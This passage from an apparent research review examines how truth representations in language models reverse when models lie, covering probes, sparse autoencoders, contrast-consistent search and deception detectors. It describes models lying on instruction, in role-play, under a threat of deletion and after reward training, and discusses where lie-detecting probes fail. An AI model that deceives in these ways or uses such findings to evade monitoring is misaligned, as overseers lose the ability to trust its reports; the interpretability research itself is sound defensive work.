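Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found that similar layers matter for a different kind of lie. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie when asked questions such as what the capital of Australia is, then switched off parts of the model to see when it stopped lying. Much of the computation that produces the lie happens at the fixed formatting tokens that a chat program inserts between the user's question and the model's answer. At these tokens, the model uses information from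 the subject of the question at around layer 10 and from the words that ask for a lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last token then receives the result at around layer 13. For the first two steps, Huan and colleagues blocked attention in five layers at a time, so their estimates are compatible with a change that starts at layer 9.

Switching off the MLPs at the formatting tokens, in roughly the first 15 layers, often made the model tell the truth. Doing so had much less effect when the model was told to answer truthfully. Huan and colleagues also found that setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads to zero reduced false answers to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. If models commonly prepare the lie at tokens before the last one, that may explain why Campbell and colleagues achieved so little by patching only the last token.

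Huan and colleagues do not compare truth directions, so their results show where in the model lying happens but not whether truth directions reverse. Their lies are also not simple negations, since a model that avoids "Canberra" can answer "Sydney" or "Melbourne". They found a similar structure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they place at layers 13 to 23 in the text but at layers 10 to 20 in a figure caption. That model has 28 layers, so the two ranges together run from 36% to 82% of the way through it.

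### Shifts in average features

Long and colleagues also found a sharp change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at layers 10 to 15, but they measured something other than the angle between truth directions. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation x as a combination of a few features out of a very large set:

x ≈ W f(x) + b

Here f(x) is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Each column of W is the direction for one feature, and b is a constant. Training favours an accurate reconstruction of x from few active features, in the hope that each feature will be something a person can interpret. The autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B have about 128,000 features at each layer, compared with 4,096 numbers in the activation.

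The researchers averaged the feature strengths over each dataset in each condition. For statements about cities, the averages under truthful and deceptive instructions diverged sharply at layers 10 to 15. The averages differed much less between the truthful prompt and a neutral one, which asks for an assessment without mentioning honesty. The shift under deceptive instructions also appeared with more varied statements, for which a two-dimensional plot no longer separated true from false.

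This is compatible with parallel truth directions in the early layers, because an average over the whole dataset mixes true and false statements. If there are equal numbers of both, the result is essentially a condition offset, computed on feature strengths instead of activations. Such an offset can be large even when the truth directions are identical, as in the earlier example.

The same measure could also miss a perfect reversal. In the earlier example with no offset, both conditions contain the same set of activations, so their average features would be identical. The sharp shift at layers 10 to 15 shows that the instruction has a strong effect there, but the truth directions could still be either parallel or anti-parallel.

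Long and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the answer that the model was instructed to give. The probes worked well in all conditions, best at around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each prompt had its own probe, so the boundaries between the two classes could differ, although the researchers infer that "a single mid-layer hyper-plane" works under all the prompts. In the lying condition, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts one also predicts the other with its sign changed. The probes' accuracy therefore confirms that true and false remain distinguishable when the model lies, but it doesn't measure the angle between the honest and lying truth directions. If one probe did predict the instructed answer in both conditions, true statements would already be on opposite sides of its boundary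 under honest and lying prompts at that layer.

### Lies without an instruction to lie

In most of these experiments, the researchers tell the model to answer falsely. Yang and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct roles in which a lie would merely be useful. In one example, the model is a Volkswagen salesman who should do whatever he can to make the sale. When a customer asks whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident, the model answers that it was. In another, the model is a legal assistant who earns a high reward if the client chooses an expensive service, although, according to the prompt, a cheaper one would suit the client better. One set of scenarios came from MASK, a benchmark of honesty in AI systems, and GPT-4o wrote the other.

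The cosine between the truth directions fell across the layers here too, which makes it less likely that the reversal is just a response to words such as "lie" in the prompt. But Yang and colleagues show the fall only as curves, without an average r or a permutation test, so it is hard to tell how much of it exceeds chance.

They also tested how similar role-play lies are to instructed ones. For each trial, they recorded the activation's position at every layer along the truth direction, the condition offset and the difference between successful and failed lies. They then trained a classifier on these positions to distinguish three kinds of trial, which for instructed lies were honest answers, successful lies and failed lies. Chance accuracy is 33%.

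| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 90% | 68% |
| Role-play | 76% | 82% |

The two kinds of lie evidently have much in common, but the classifier uses all three directions at once and could rely largely on the condition offset. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the truth directions behave the same way for both. Even among instructed lies, accuracy fell from 90% to 77% on lying prompts the classifier had not seen.

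*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports an exception. The study used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. The system prompt stated a fact, said that the user did not know it, and told the model it would be deleted if it revealed the truth. Under this threat, the model lied at least 60% of the time on each of the six topics in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset.

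Up to layers 43 and 44 of 64, the activations separated mainly by condition. True and false statements then separated within each condition, up to layers 51 and 52. In the remaining layers the truth directions did not reverse, although they had in earlier work and Wang and colleagues expected the same here. The true and false statements under threat moved back together, while those in the neutral condition stayed apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an internal conflict or moral dilemma.

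The researchers may simply have missed the reversal. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, where a reasoning model is about to start thinking rather than answer. If the reversal accompanies the answer, it might appear only at the end of the chain of thought. They also judged the directions from two-dimensional plots, without reporting a cosine, so they would not have seen a turn along other axes.

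Honest answers among the threatened trials could produce the same result. If every lie completely reversed a truth direction d and every honest answer left it unchanged, the average direction with 60% lies would be 0.4d − 0.6d = −0.2d. True and false statements would be only a fifth as far apart as before, so the reversal would be easy to miss. This could happen at the last token of the prompt only if the activations there already reflected whether the model was going to lie.

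QwQ-32B is therefore a weak counterexample. But its test also differs from those of the other models in several ways: QwQ-32B reasons before answering, lies under threat, and is given the truth in the prompt. The reversal found with instructed lies might therefore not have appeared even if Wang and colleagues had measured at a later token.

### Results by model

The depths in this table mark different events. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under instructed lies, Yang and colleagues give the layer where the cosine starts to fall, whereas Campbell and colleagues give the layers where they think the negation happens. Neither Long and colleagues nor Huan and colleagues compared truth directions, so their depths show only where lying changes the activations or where the model prepares the lie.

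| Source | Model | Kind of lie | Relative depth | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Llama-2-70b-chat | Instructed | 24–29% | Yes, in many attention heads |
| *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* | Llama-2-7b-chat | Instructed | 41–47% | Yes |
| *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* | Qwen-1.8b-chat | Instructed, but the model did not lie | None | No, nearly parallel throughout |
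| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instructed | 28% | Partial, about 117° on average |
| Yang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Instructed | Not stated | Weaker and noisier |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Instructed | Not stated | Curves only, no exception mentioned |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Agreeing with a wrong opinion | Not stated | Claimed, but no larger than chance |
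| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Role-play | Not stated | Cosine falls, but no test against chance |
| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instructed | 31–47% | Not tested |
| Huan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instructed, with open questions | 31–47% | Not tested |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instructed, with open questions | 36–82% | Not tested |
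| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B | Under threat | None | No, judged from two-dimensional plots |

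## What it is that reverses

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the lying model estimates whether a statement is true and then negates the estimate. If so, the later layers would represent a true statement the way an honest model represents a false one, and the original estimate would be gone.

Another possibility is that the estimate stays and the model adds its intended answer beside it. The two agree when the model is honest and disagree when it lies. A probe trained in the honest condition picks up both, so its output would reverse once the intended answer became larger than the estimate, even though nothing had negated the estimate.

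The model may also apply a general "give the opposite" operation to whatever it has worked out, whether or not that concerns truth. It could do this in either of the ways above, by overwriting the estimate or by writing the result somewhere else.

### Why an intention to lie is not enough

The "intent bit" that Campbell and colleagues mention could mean either an intention to lie, which is the same for every statement in the lying condition, or the intended answer to a particular statement. An intention to lie cannot cause the reversal by itself, because it would add the same vector to true and false statements. That vector would cancel out of d_L and appear only in the condition offset.

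The model still needs such a signal to work out its answer. It should answer "true" if it is honest and the statement is true, or if it is lying and the statement is false. No weighted sum of truth and intention follows this pattern, so the model has to compute the intended answer in a separate, nonlinear step.

### Two components with changing weights

A small model shows how this extra component can reverse the truth direction. It is an illustration and not a description of any real network. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let y be +1 if the intended answer is "true" and −1 if it is "false". Let u and w be two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let

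activation = a·t·u + b·y·w

where a and b are the strengths of the two components. In the honest condition y = t, and in the lying condition y = −t. The truth directions are therefore

d_H = 2(au + bw)

d_L = 2(au − bw)

and the cosine between them is

cos(d_H, d_L) = (a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

The table gives this cosine for several strengths, along with the transfer accuracy of a probe that points along d_H. The last column shows results with random noise added in every direction, with a standard deviation of 1.

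| a, b | Cosine | Angle | Transfer accuracy without noise | Transfer accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 0.80 | 37° | 100% | 99% |
| 5, 4 | 0.22 | 77° | 100% | 92% |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 90° | Every score is exactly 0 | 50% |
| 4, 5 | −0.22 | 103° | 0% | 8% |
| 1, 3 | −0.80 | 143° | 0% | 1% |

The truth directions go from nearly parallel to nearly anti-parallel even though u and w stay fixed and a keeps its sign. The cosine between the truth directions approaches −1 as b becomes much larger than a. So the truth directions can reverse without the model negating its estimate of truth.

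The cosine falls gradually, but transfer accuracy drops abruptly around a = b. Between the second and fourth rows, the directions turn by only 26° while accuracy with noise falls from 92% to 8%. The honest probe gives a true statement in the lying condition a score proportional to a² − b², so without noise, accuracy depends only on the sign of that difference. The "sharp" divergence Campbell and colleagues describe could therefore be the same process as the gradual rotation Yang and colleagues describe.

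For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a late cosine of about −0.447 would mean that the answer component is 1.6 times as strong as the truth component. This two-component model may also explain why single attention heads might reverse more completely than the residual stream. A head can pass on only the intended answer, so the truth component a is zero in its output. In the residual stream, an early estimate of truth remains until a later layer cancels it.

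### What the sum and difference would settle

Adding and subtracting the two truth directions separates the components:

d_H + d_L = 4au

d_H − d_L = 4bw

The cosine can fall because *a* shrinks or because *b* grows. Measuring the sum and the difference at each layer would show which happens, and whether the answer is represented along its own direction or along the one that represented truth in earlier layers.

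| What happens in the later layers | d_H + d_L | d_H − d_L |
|---|---|---|
| The intended answer outweighs the estimate | Keeps its length | Grows along a new direction |
| The model negates the estimate in place | Shrinks to zero | Grows along the earlier truth direction |
| The estimate fades and the answer replaces it | Shrinks to zero | Grows along a new direction |

Yang and colleagues computed the averages that this test needs, but they report cosines, not these lengths. The stream usually gets longer with depth, so the lengths should be measured relative to its typical length at each layer. The sum also includes any other difference between the true and false sentences that is present in both conditions, such as subject matter. Shuffling the truth labels would show how long the sum would be by chance.

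### When truth and answer cannot be told apart

In the lying condition, the intended answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could be just as accurate if the model kept only its intended answer. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model has kept its estimate of truth. Long and colleagues nonetheless conclude from their probes that the model's "factual signal is preserved".

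*The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that, on trials where the model is supposed to lie, a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. For a probe trained on honest trials, an AUROC of 0.006 for truth therefore means an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. These scores alone can't distinguish a reversed truth signal from a signal for the prescribed answer.

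The word the model outputs is a third thing to separate. A model that swaps the labels "True" and "False" on request outputs the opposite word, but its answer isn't false under the swapped labels. Llama-2-70b-chat mostly did not follow the one prompt of this kind that Campbell and colleagues tried. The question "Is this statement false?" would also reverse the answer word without requiring a lie.

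### Random letters as answers

Dylan Jayabahu separates all three in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, using a game in which the code for answering changes on every trial. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one letter from that trial's code, such as L for 0 and K for 1.

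Some of the models were told to deceive rivals. Others learned to do so without being told, through reinforcement learning that rewarded true answers to allies and false ones to rivals.

Jayabahu trained one probe for the secret bit on ally trials only and another on both ally and rival trials. The table shows their AUROC on new rival trials at the final layer.

| Model | Source of the behaviour | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
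|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average of three runs | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward, but gives all rivals the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward, but gives all rivals the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

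The first five rows are strong evidence that the reversal is not about answer tokens, at least in this game. On ally trials the letter is unrelated to the secret bit, so learning the letter would not help a probe predict the bit. Jayabahu also tried a version with the digits 0 and 1 as answers. Removing the direction that distinguishes those digits in the model's output step and retraining the probe left its AUROC at 0.000 on a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B.

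The probes trained on both kinds of trial are evidence against complete negation. If the truth directions for allies and rivals were exactly opposite, any direction that ranked ally trials correctly would rank rival trials backwards, and a probe trained equally on both would be unlikely to rank the rival trials perfectly. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe trained on both reaches an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4 of 42 and stays there, so truth remains readable at the layers where the probe trained only on allies reverses. In one of the three runs, the ally-trained probe's AUROC falls to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27.

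This comparison is limited because the probe trained on both had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not keep its scores on new ally trials. More importantly, the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe could be detecting a copy retained from the prompt instead of something the model computed.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive, the probe trained on both ally and rival trials stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, so it was not just picking up a number stated in the prompt. In a repeat, the probe trained on ally trials fell to 0.374, but the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered only 73.3% of ally trials correctly. So far, reliable lying, a full reversal and a surviving truth component have appeared together only when the prompt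 states the truth.

### Whether the reversal follows the model's own answer

The last two rows of the table help separate the prescribed answer from the answer the model actually gives. The models in these rows told every rival the same value whatever the secret bit was, so their answers to rivals were unrelated to the truth, while the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth. If the probes had been picking up the prescribed answer, they would have inverted here too, but they scored 0.815 and 0.969.

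The two-component model predicts this. When y is the same for true and false statements, it cancels from the difference, leaving d_L = 2au, which has a positive cosine with d_H. A similar argument may explain why the probe for an instructed Mistral-7B scored 0.970 even though the model lied on every rival trial in the version with digits. The model answered only 53% of ally trials truthfully, so the probe could hardly have learned the intended answer from them.

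In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the result can also depend heavily on the probe. A probe trained on the ally trials of one wording of the instruction to deceive rivals scored 0.080 on that wording's rival trials. A probe trained on another wording's ally trials scored 0.986 on those same rival trials. Both probes scored perfectly on the first wording's ally trials. In the two-component model, the first probe gave more weight to the answer and the second gave more to the truth. Whether a probe trained only on honest data reverses therefore depends partly on how it combines the two components.

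The probes also give a rough estimate of how far the truth directions turn. In four reward-trained models, the cosine between the direction trained on allies and the one trained on both was 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer. If the direction trained on both is a pure truth direction, the two-component model gives a cosine between d_H and d_L of −0.44 to −0.30. That range is close to the average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and well short of a full reversal. But logistic probes don't measure differences of averages, so the agreement with Llama may be partly luck.

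Failed lies, in which a model answers truthfully despite an instruction to lie, fit this account less well. In these cases y equals t, so the truth directions should be parallel. In the limited data from Yang and colleagues, they are at about a right angle, perhaps because the model prepared a lie in the middle layers and dropped it before answering. Another possible explanation is that the instruction changes the truth direction in a way that does not depend on the answer.

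Steering, or adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, gives a hint about which component affects behaviour. Jayabahu steered the instructed Gemma-2-9B at layer 32 and measured the share of truthful answers to rivals when the secret bit was 1. Adding various amounts of the direction trained on allies moved that share between 16.1% and 92.9%. The direction trained on both allies and rivals, which was the better detector of truth, moved it only between 36.5% and 52.4%. We would expect this if the later layers used the intended answer but not the truth component. But adding the same amount of a direction on every trial may simply favour the answer "1", so the result doesn't show that the model uses either component.

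### Errors that are not negations

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, separated truth from the model's answer in a different way. They trained 96 models, from eight base models on 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For addition, Bob calls a result true if it equals the correct sum with its first digit raised by one, so Bob, like Alice, rejects most wrong sums.

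Because Bob's answers are not the opposite of the truth, a probe can't recover the truth in his contexts just by predicting his answer and flipping it. On hard questions, final-layer probes trained to predict Bob's answers separated true from false with an average AUROC of only 0.53. Probes trained on the correct answers in the same contexts reached 0.862, close to the 0.867 in Alice's contexts. So probes could still read the truth from the final layer when the model was about to give a different answer.

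Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Alice's contexts alone and tested them on Bob's. These probes usually followed the correct answer in the middle layers but transferred less predictably in later layers. This is consistent with an answer component that grows with depth.

The experiment does not quite settle what happens in an instructed lie. To lie about a simple statement, a model has to start from the truth and reverse it. A quirky model can often produce Bob's answer without using the truth. In one dataset, his answer depends only on whether a sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". Such a model may be less likely to overwrite its estimate of the truth than one that computes the lie from that estimate.

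### Timing, and a reversal without a lie

In Llama-2-70b-chat, the reversal happens well before the layers that produce most of the answer, so what reverses could be an intended answer that the model has not yet turned into a word.

If the intended answer contributes to d_H, simply asking for a judgement should also change the truth direction, because without a question the model has no answer to prepare. Poulis and colleagues found that instructing a model to evaluate whether a statement is correct changes the truth direction considerably. This fits the two-component account, although the instruction could also change how the model processes the statement.

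The left-right task of Yang and colleagues shows that a reversal can occur in a task that doesn't involve lying or truth. The same derivation applies if t is the plant's side from Alice's point of view and y is the side the model will name. When the question is about Bob, y = −t. Yang and colleagues interpret the similar results in the two tasks as a sign of a general mechanism that transforms representations. But two unrelated mechanisms would give the same cosines if each wrote the opposite of an earlier estimate. Patching could test whether the tasks share a mechanism. If the heads that make the model lie also make it switch from Alice's side to Bob's, that would be good evidence that they do.

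### Whether instructed lies measure obedience

Another objection is that a model told to lie is only following instructions. Glover, the founder of the company CapSen AI, applies this to the work of Campbell and colleagues in the post *Caught and Corrected*. A direction built from instructed lies may reflect compliance with the word "lie" rather than deception, in which case it might miss the lies that matter most in practice, such as a model hiding its own mistake.

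Models' behaviour gives some support to the distinction. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares lies that are useful to a model with lies it is told to tell. In a low-trust setting, Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate of lying rose from 9.38% without an instruction to lie to 87.50% with one, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 53.12% to 85.94%. The instructed prompts also contained a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction may not account for all of the increase. Still, a model's ability to lie on request is weak evidence of how often it will lie unprompted.

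Probes trained on instructed deception also detect spontaneous deception, as is commonly pointed out in reply, but they distinguish deception from honesty rather than true statements from false ones. Their success therefore concerns something more like the condition offset than the reversal. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) recounts that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models told to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios such as insider trading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* gives their AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probe partly responds to whether a scenario relates to deception at all.

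Glover's results are also some evidence that the two kinds of deception overlap. He placed four models in 48 scenarios that gave them a reason to hide something but no instruction to do so, and another language model graded about 6,900 responses. The difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest answers detected deception with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97. Adding the honest direction raised the share of honest responses from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, even when the prompt included an order to hide the problem. However, the models mostly concealed facts instead of stating falsehoods, and Glover did not compare truth directions.

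The reversal is not just a reaction to the word "lie". The best evidence for this comes from the reward-trained models in Jayabahu's game, which were not instructed to lie. He compared eight pairs of reward-trained and instructed models that told allies the truth and lied to rivals on every trial. The probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.000 for both models in every pair. The role-play lies that Yang and colleagues studied also support this conclusion, though less strongly.

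The reward-trained models were still doing what their training rewarded, so a broader form of the objection still applies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) studies a related problem using a dataset that separates objective truth from the answer a user expects. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth transferred to the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on lies where the usual expectation was inverted. A probe trained on all these domains did well on all of them. A user's expectations can therefore cause a truth probe to fail, which is relevant to instructed lying because someone who asks for a lie expects a false answer.

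If the model's intended answer reverses the truth direction, obedience and deception should produce the same reversal whenever they lead to the same false answer. Observing the reversal would then not be enough to tell them apart.

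## The case for a representation of truth that ignores context

A direction that reverses when a model lies makes a poor lie detector, because anyone using it must already know whether the model is lying. Researchers would prefer a readout that shows what the model takes to be true, regardless of what it goes on to write. Campbell and colleagues hope to find this context-invariant representation in earlier layers, and trace the idea to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022).

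Burns and colleagues worried that common training methods reward falsehoods. A model trained to imitate human text learns common misconceptions, and one trained to earn approval from human raters can learn to write errors they miss. More human labels won't help with questions that people cannot answer. They therefore looked for truth in the activations without using labels or the model's own answers. In their example, a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying, might still represent internally whether it is lying.

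### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns every yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one text in each pair is true. A linear probe uses the activations for each text to estimate the probability that the text is true, written p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word. A probe that detected only this word could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question, which would be perfectly coherent and useless. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train the probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all questions:

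loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the right-hand term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Some example values:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
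| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

For the question about cats, the top row is right and the one below it is wrong, but both have the same loss. CCS therefore finds a direction without determining which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues report whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy on the test questions.

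Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the data, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other tasks. The researchers suggest that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task.

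### The test with misleading prompts

They also tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting a series of incorrectly answered questions before each prompt. Most of the models were unaffected. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This is some evidence that a probe can stay accurate when the output gets worse, but UnifiedQA was hardly lying, since it still answered 71% of the questions correctly. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual. They did not test CCS on lying or deception, because they knew of no established way to do so.

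UnifiedQA consists of an encoder, which reads the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. The steady accuracy of CCS was measured in the encoder. In the decoder, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's answers. As in the lying experiments, the context had more effect on the part of the model closer to the output, although nothing reversed here.

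### Other features that satisfy the loss

The equal loss in the top two rows of the table causes a more serious problem. Each question adds its own term to the loss, so reversing the probe's answer to any one question leaves the total unchanged. A probe that answered "yes" to every question with an even number of letters could achieve the same loss as one that answered correctly. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this holds for any yes-no property of the questions.

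Their proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. They therefore ran experiments, mostly with Google DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B. In one, each text was a question about the sentiment of a film review and ended with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two other methods that use no labels classified sentiment no better than chance. The other two methods mostly classified the texts by the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes.

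A more realistic version included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt contained examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the new texts, but when a text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given. These probes differed from the accurate ones only in their random starting values.

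One reply, from Burns in 2022, is that a model has only a few features resembling truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text on the internet requires a model to represent what many different people believe, including political groups, famous individuals and followers of various superstitions. Neither side has counted these features. Picking the right one could also be hard, because most people's beliefs agree with the truth on easy questions.

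*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that subtracting the two averages removes only the most prominent unwanted difference, and the next most prominent may not be truth either. It tries to fix this by grouping similar pairs and normalizing each group separately. The problem was still unsolved in 2026, when Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a range of methods on datasets with a feature more prominent than truth in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. On political statements, most methods recovered the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. None of the methods was reliable, including a probe trained with labels on an easier task.

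This objection leaves open whether a representation of truth that ignores context exists. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with random words and with Alice's stated opinion, the activations were still grouped by the sentiment of the review, though less prominently. Probes trained with labels still worked well. The activations therefore still contained the correct answer, but researchers needed labels to find it.

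### Probes trained with labels

Azaria and Mitchell used labels to train a classifier on a model's activations. The classifier shows only that, on the six topics in their dataset, the activations differ between true and false input. The title of their paper claims that the model's internal state "knows when it's lying", but a model does not lie by reading a false sentence made from a table.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses labelled answers to find attention heads and directions associated with correct statements, then shifts the activations in those directions while the model writes to make its answers more truthful. This presupposes that the model can represent a correct answer it would not otherwise give. However, a direction found on one dataset may not work on others. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built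 around common misconceptions and often used in this research. The probes beat two methods based on the model's own outputs by almost 20 percentage points on TruthfulQA, but did not generalize to eight other datasets.

### From Alice's contexts to Bob's

The closest direct test of whether a representation of truth ignores context is Mallen and colleagues' transfer experiment on their "quirky" models. They trained probes in Alice's contexts, where the models answer correctly, and tested the probes in Bob's, where the models make systematic errors.

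Mallen and colleagues measure success by how much of a gap the probe closes:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

When the best method was trained in Alice's contexts and tested in Bob's, it recovered 89% of the gap between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained on Bob's answers in his contexts, and the ceiling is that of a final-layer probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts. The method's probe and these two are all scored against the truth. When the method was also trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

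This table shows the share recovered in the harder test, where 0 means the probe does no better than one trained on Bob's answers. The average covers 11 datasets.

| Probe | Average | Sentiment | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Difference of averages | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
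| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

CCS recovers less than the probes trained with labels, and much less when it trains on everything, even though being able to do so was supposed to be the advantage of a method without labels. But its probes rarely switched to the model's answer in Bob's contexts, and those that did well in Alice's contexts usually did well in Bob's too. Probes trained with labels were less predictable.

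Mallen and colleagues also found that probes transfer less predictably in later layers, while early layers give "little signal of any kind". They therefore recommend the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would use the earliest layer that reaches 0.88. This rule requires only trials in which the model is truthful, which a monitor would have to rely on.

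These results are good evidence for a representation of truth that stays the same when Alice is replaced by Bob. They provide less evidence about the kind of statement used in the lying experiments, because the models barely learned to answer differently for Bob on questions about capitals, authors and science, which left little gap to recover. Of the remaining datasets in the harder test, only the one about which hemisphere a city is in concerns facts about the world. The others concern arithmetic, sentiment and whether one sentence implies another.

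Mallen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, training probes to predict Bob's answers in his contexts. These probes did not switch to the correct answer in Alice's contexts. This suggests that the features behind Bob's errors, such as the presence of a negation word, are also fairly independent of the name in the prompt. If so, a direction can ignore context without being a truth direction.

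The training method may also have contributed to the result. Mallen and colleagues mostly used a method that changes a model's weights only slightly. When they retrained all the weights, the share that the difference of averages recovered in the harder test fell from 0.68 to 0.57. A model that learns to err through small changes may be more likely to keep its original representation of truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a later experiment with a similar design, an ally-and-rival game. Probes trained on allies also transferred perfectly to rivals at some layers before the reversal, but in this game the prompt states the truth.

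### The argument from instructed lying

Spelled out, the inference from the lying experiment to context-invariance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before the reversal, probes transfer between honest and lying prompts.
2. These probes detect truth, rather than something correlated with it.
3. The two instructions are representative of contexts in general.
4. Therefore, the early-to-middle layers contain a context-invariant representation of truth.

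### Selected heads

Probes on some attention heads do transfer before the reversal. Llama-2-70b-chat has roughly 1,500 heads up to layer 23, and Campbell and colleagues write that "a not-insignificant number" of the probes transfer well. Picking the best heads after seeing the results exaggerates how well probes transfer on a typical head. A head can also separate true statements from false ones without playing any particular role in how the model evaluates them. Mallen and colleagues tried probes with random weights, choosing only which end to call true, and found that it is not rare for a direction to separate true from false fairly well in both contexts.

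A few attention heads are enough to show that a representation of truth that ignores context exists somewhere in these layers, but not that the model as a whole represents truth the same way in both conditions. The best evidence for the broader claim comes from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Yang and colleagues found roughly parallel truth directions in the residual stream up to around layer 9.

### Truth and plausibility

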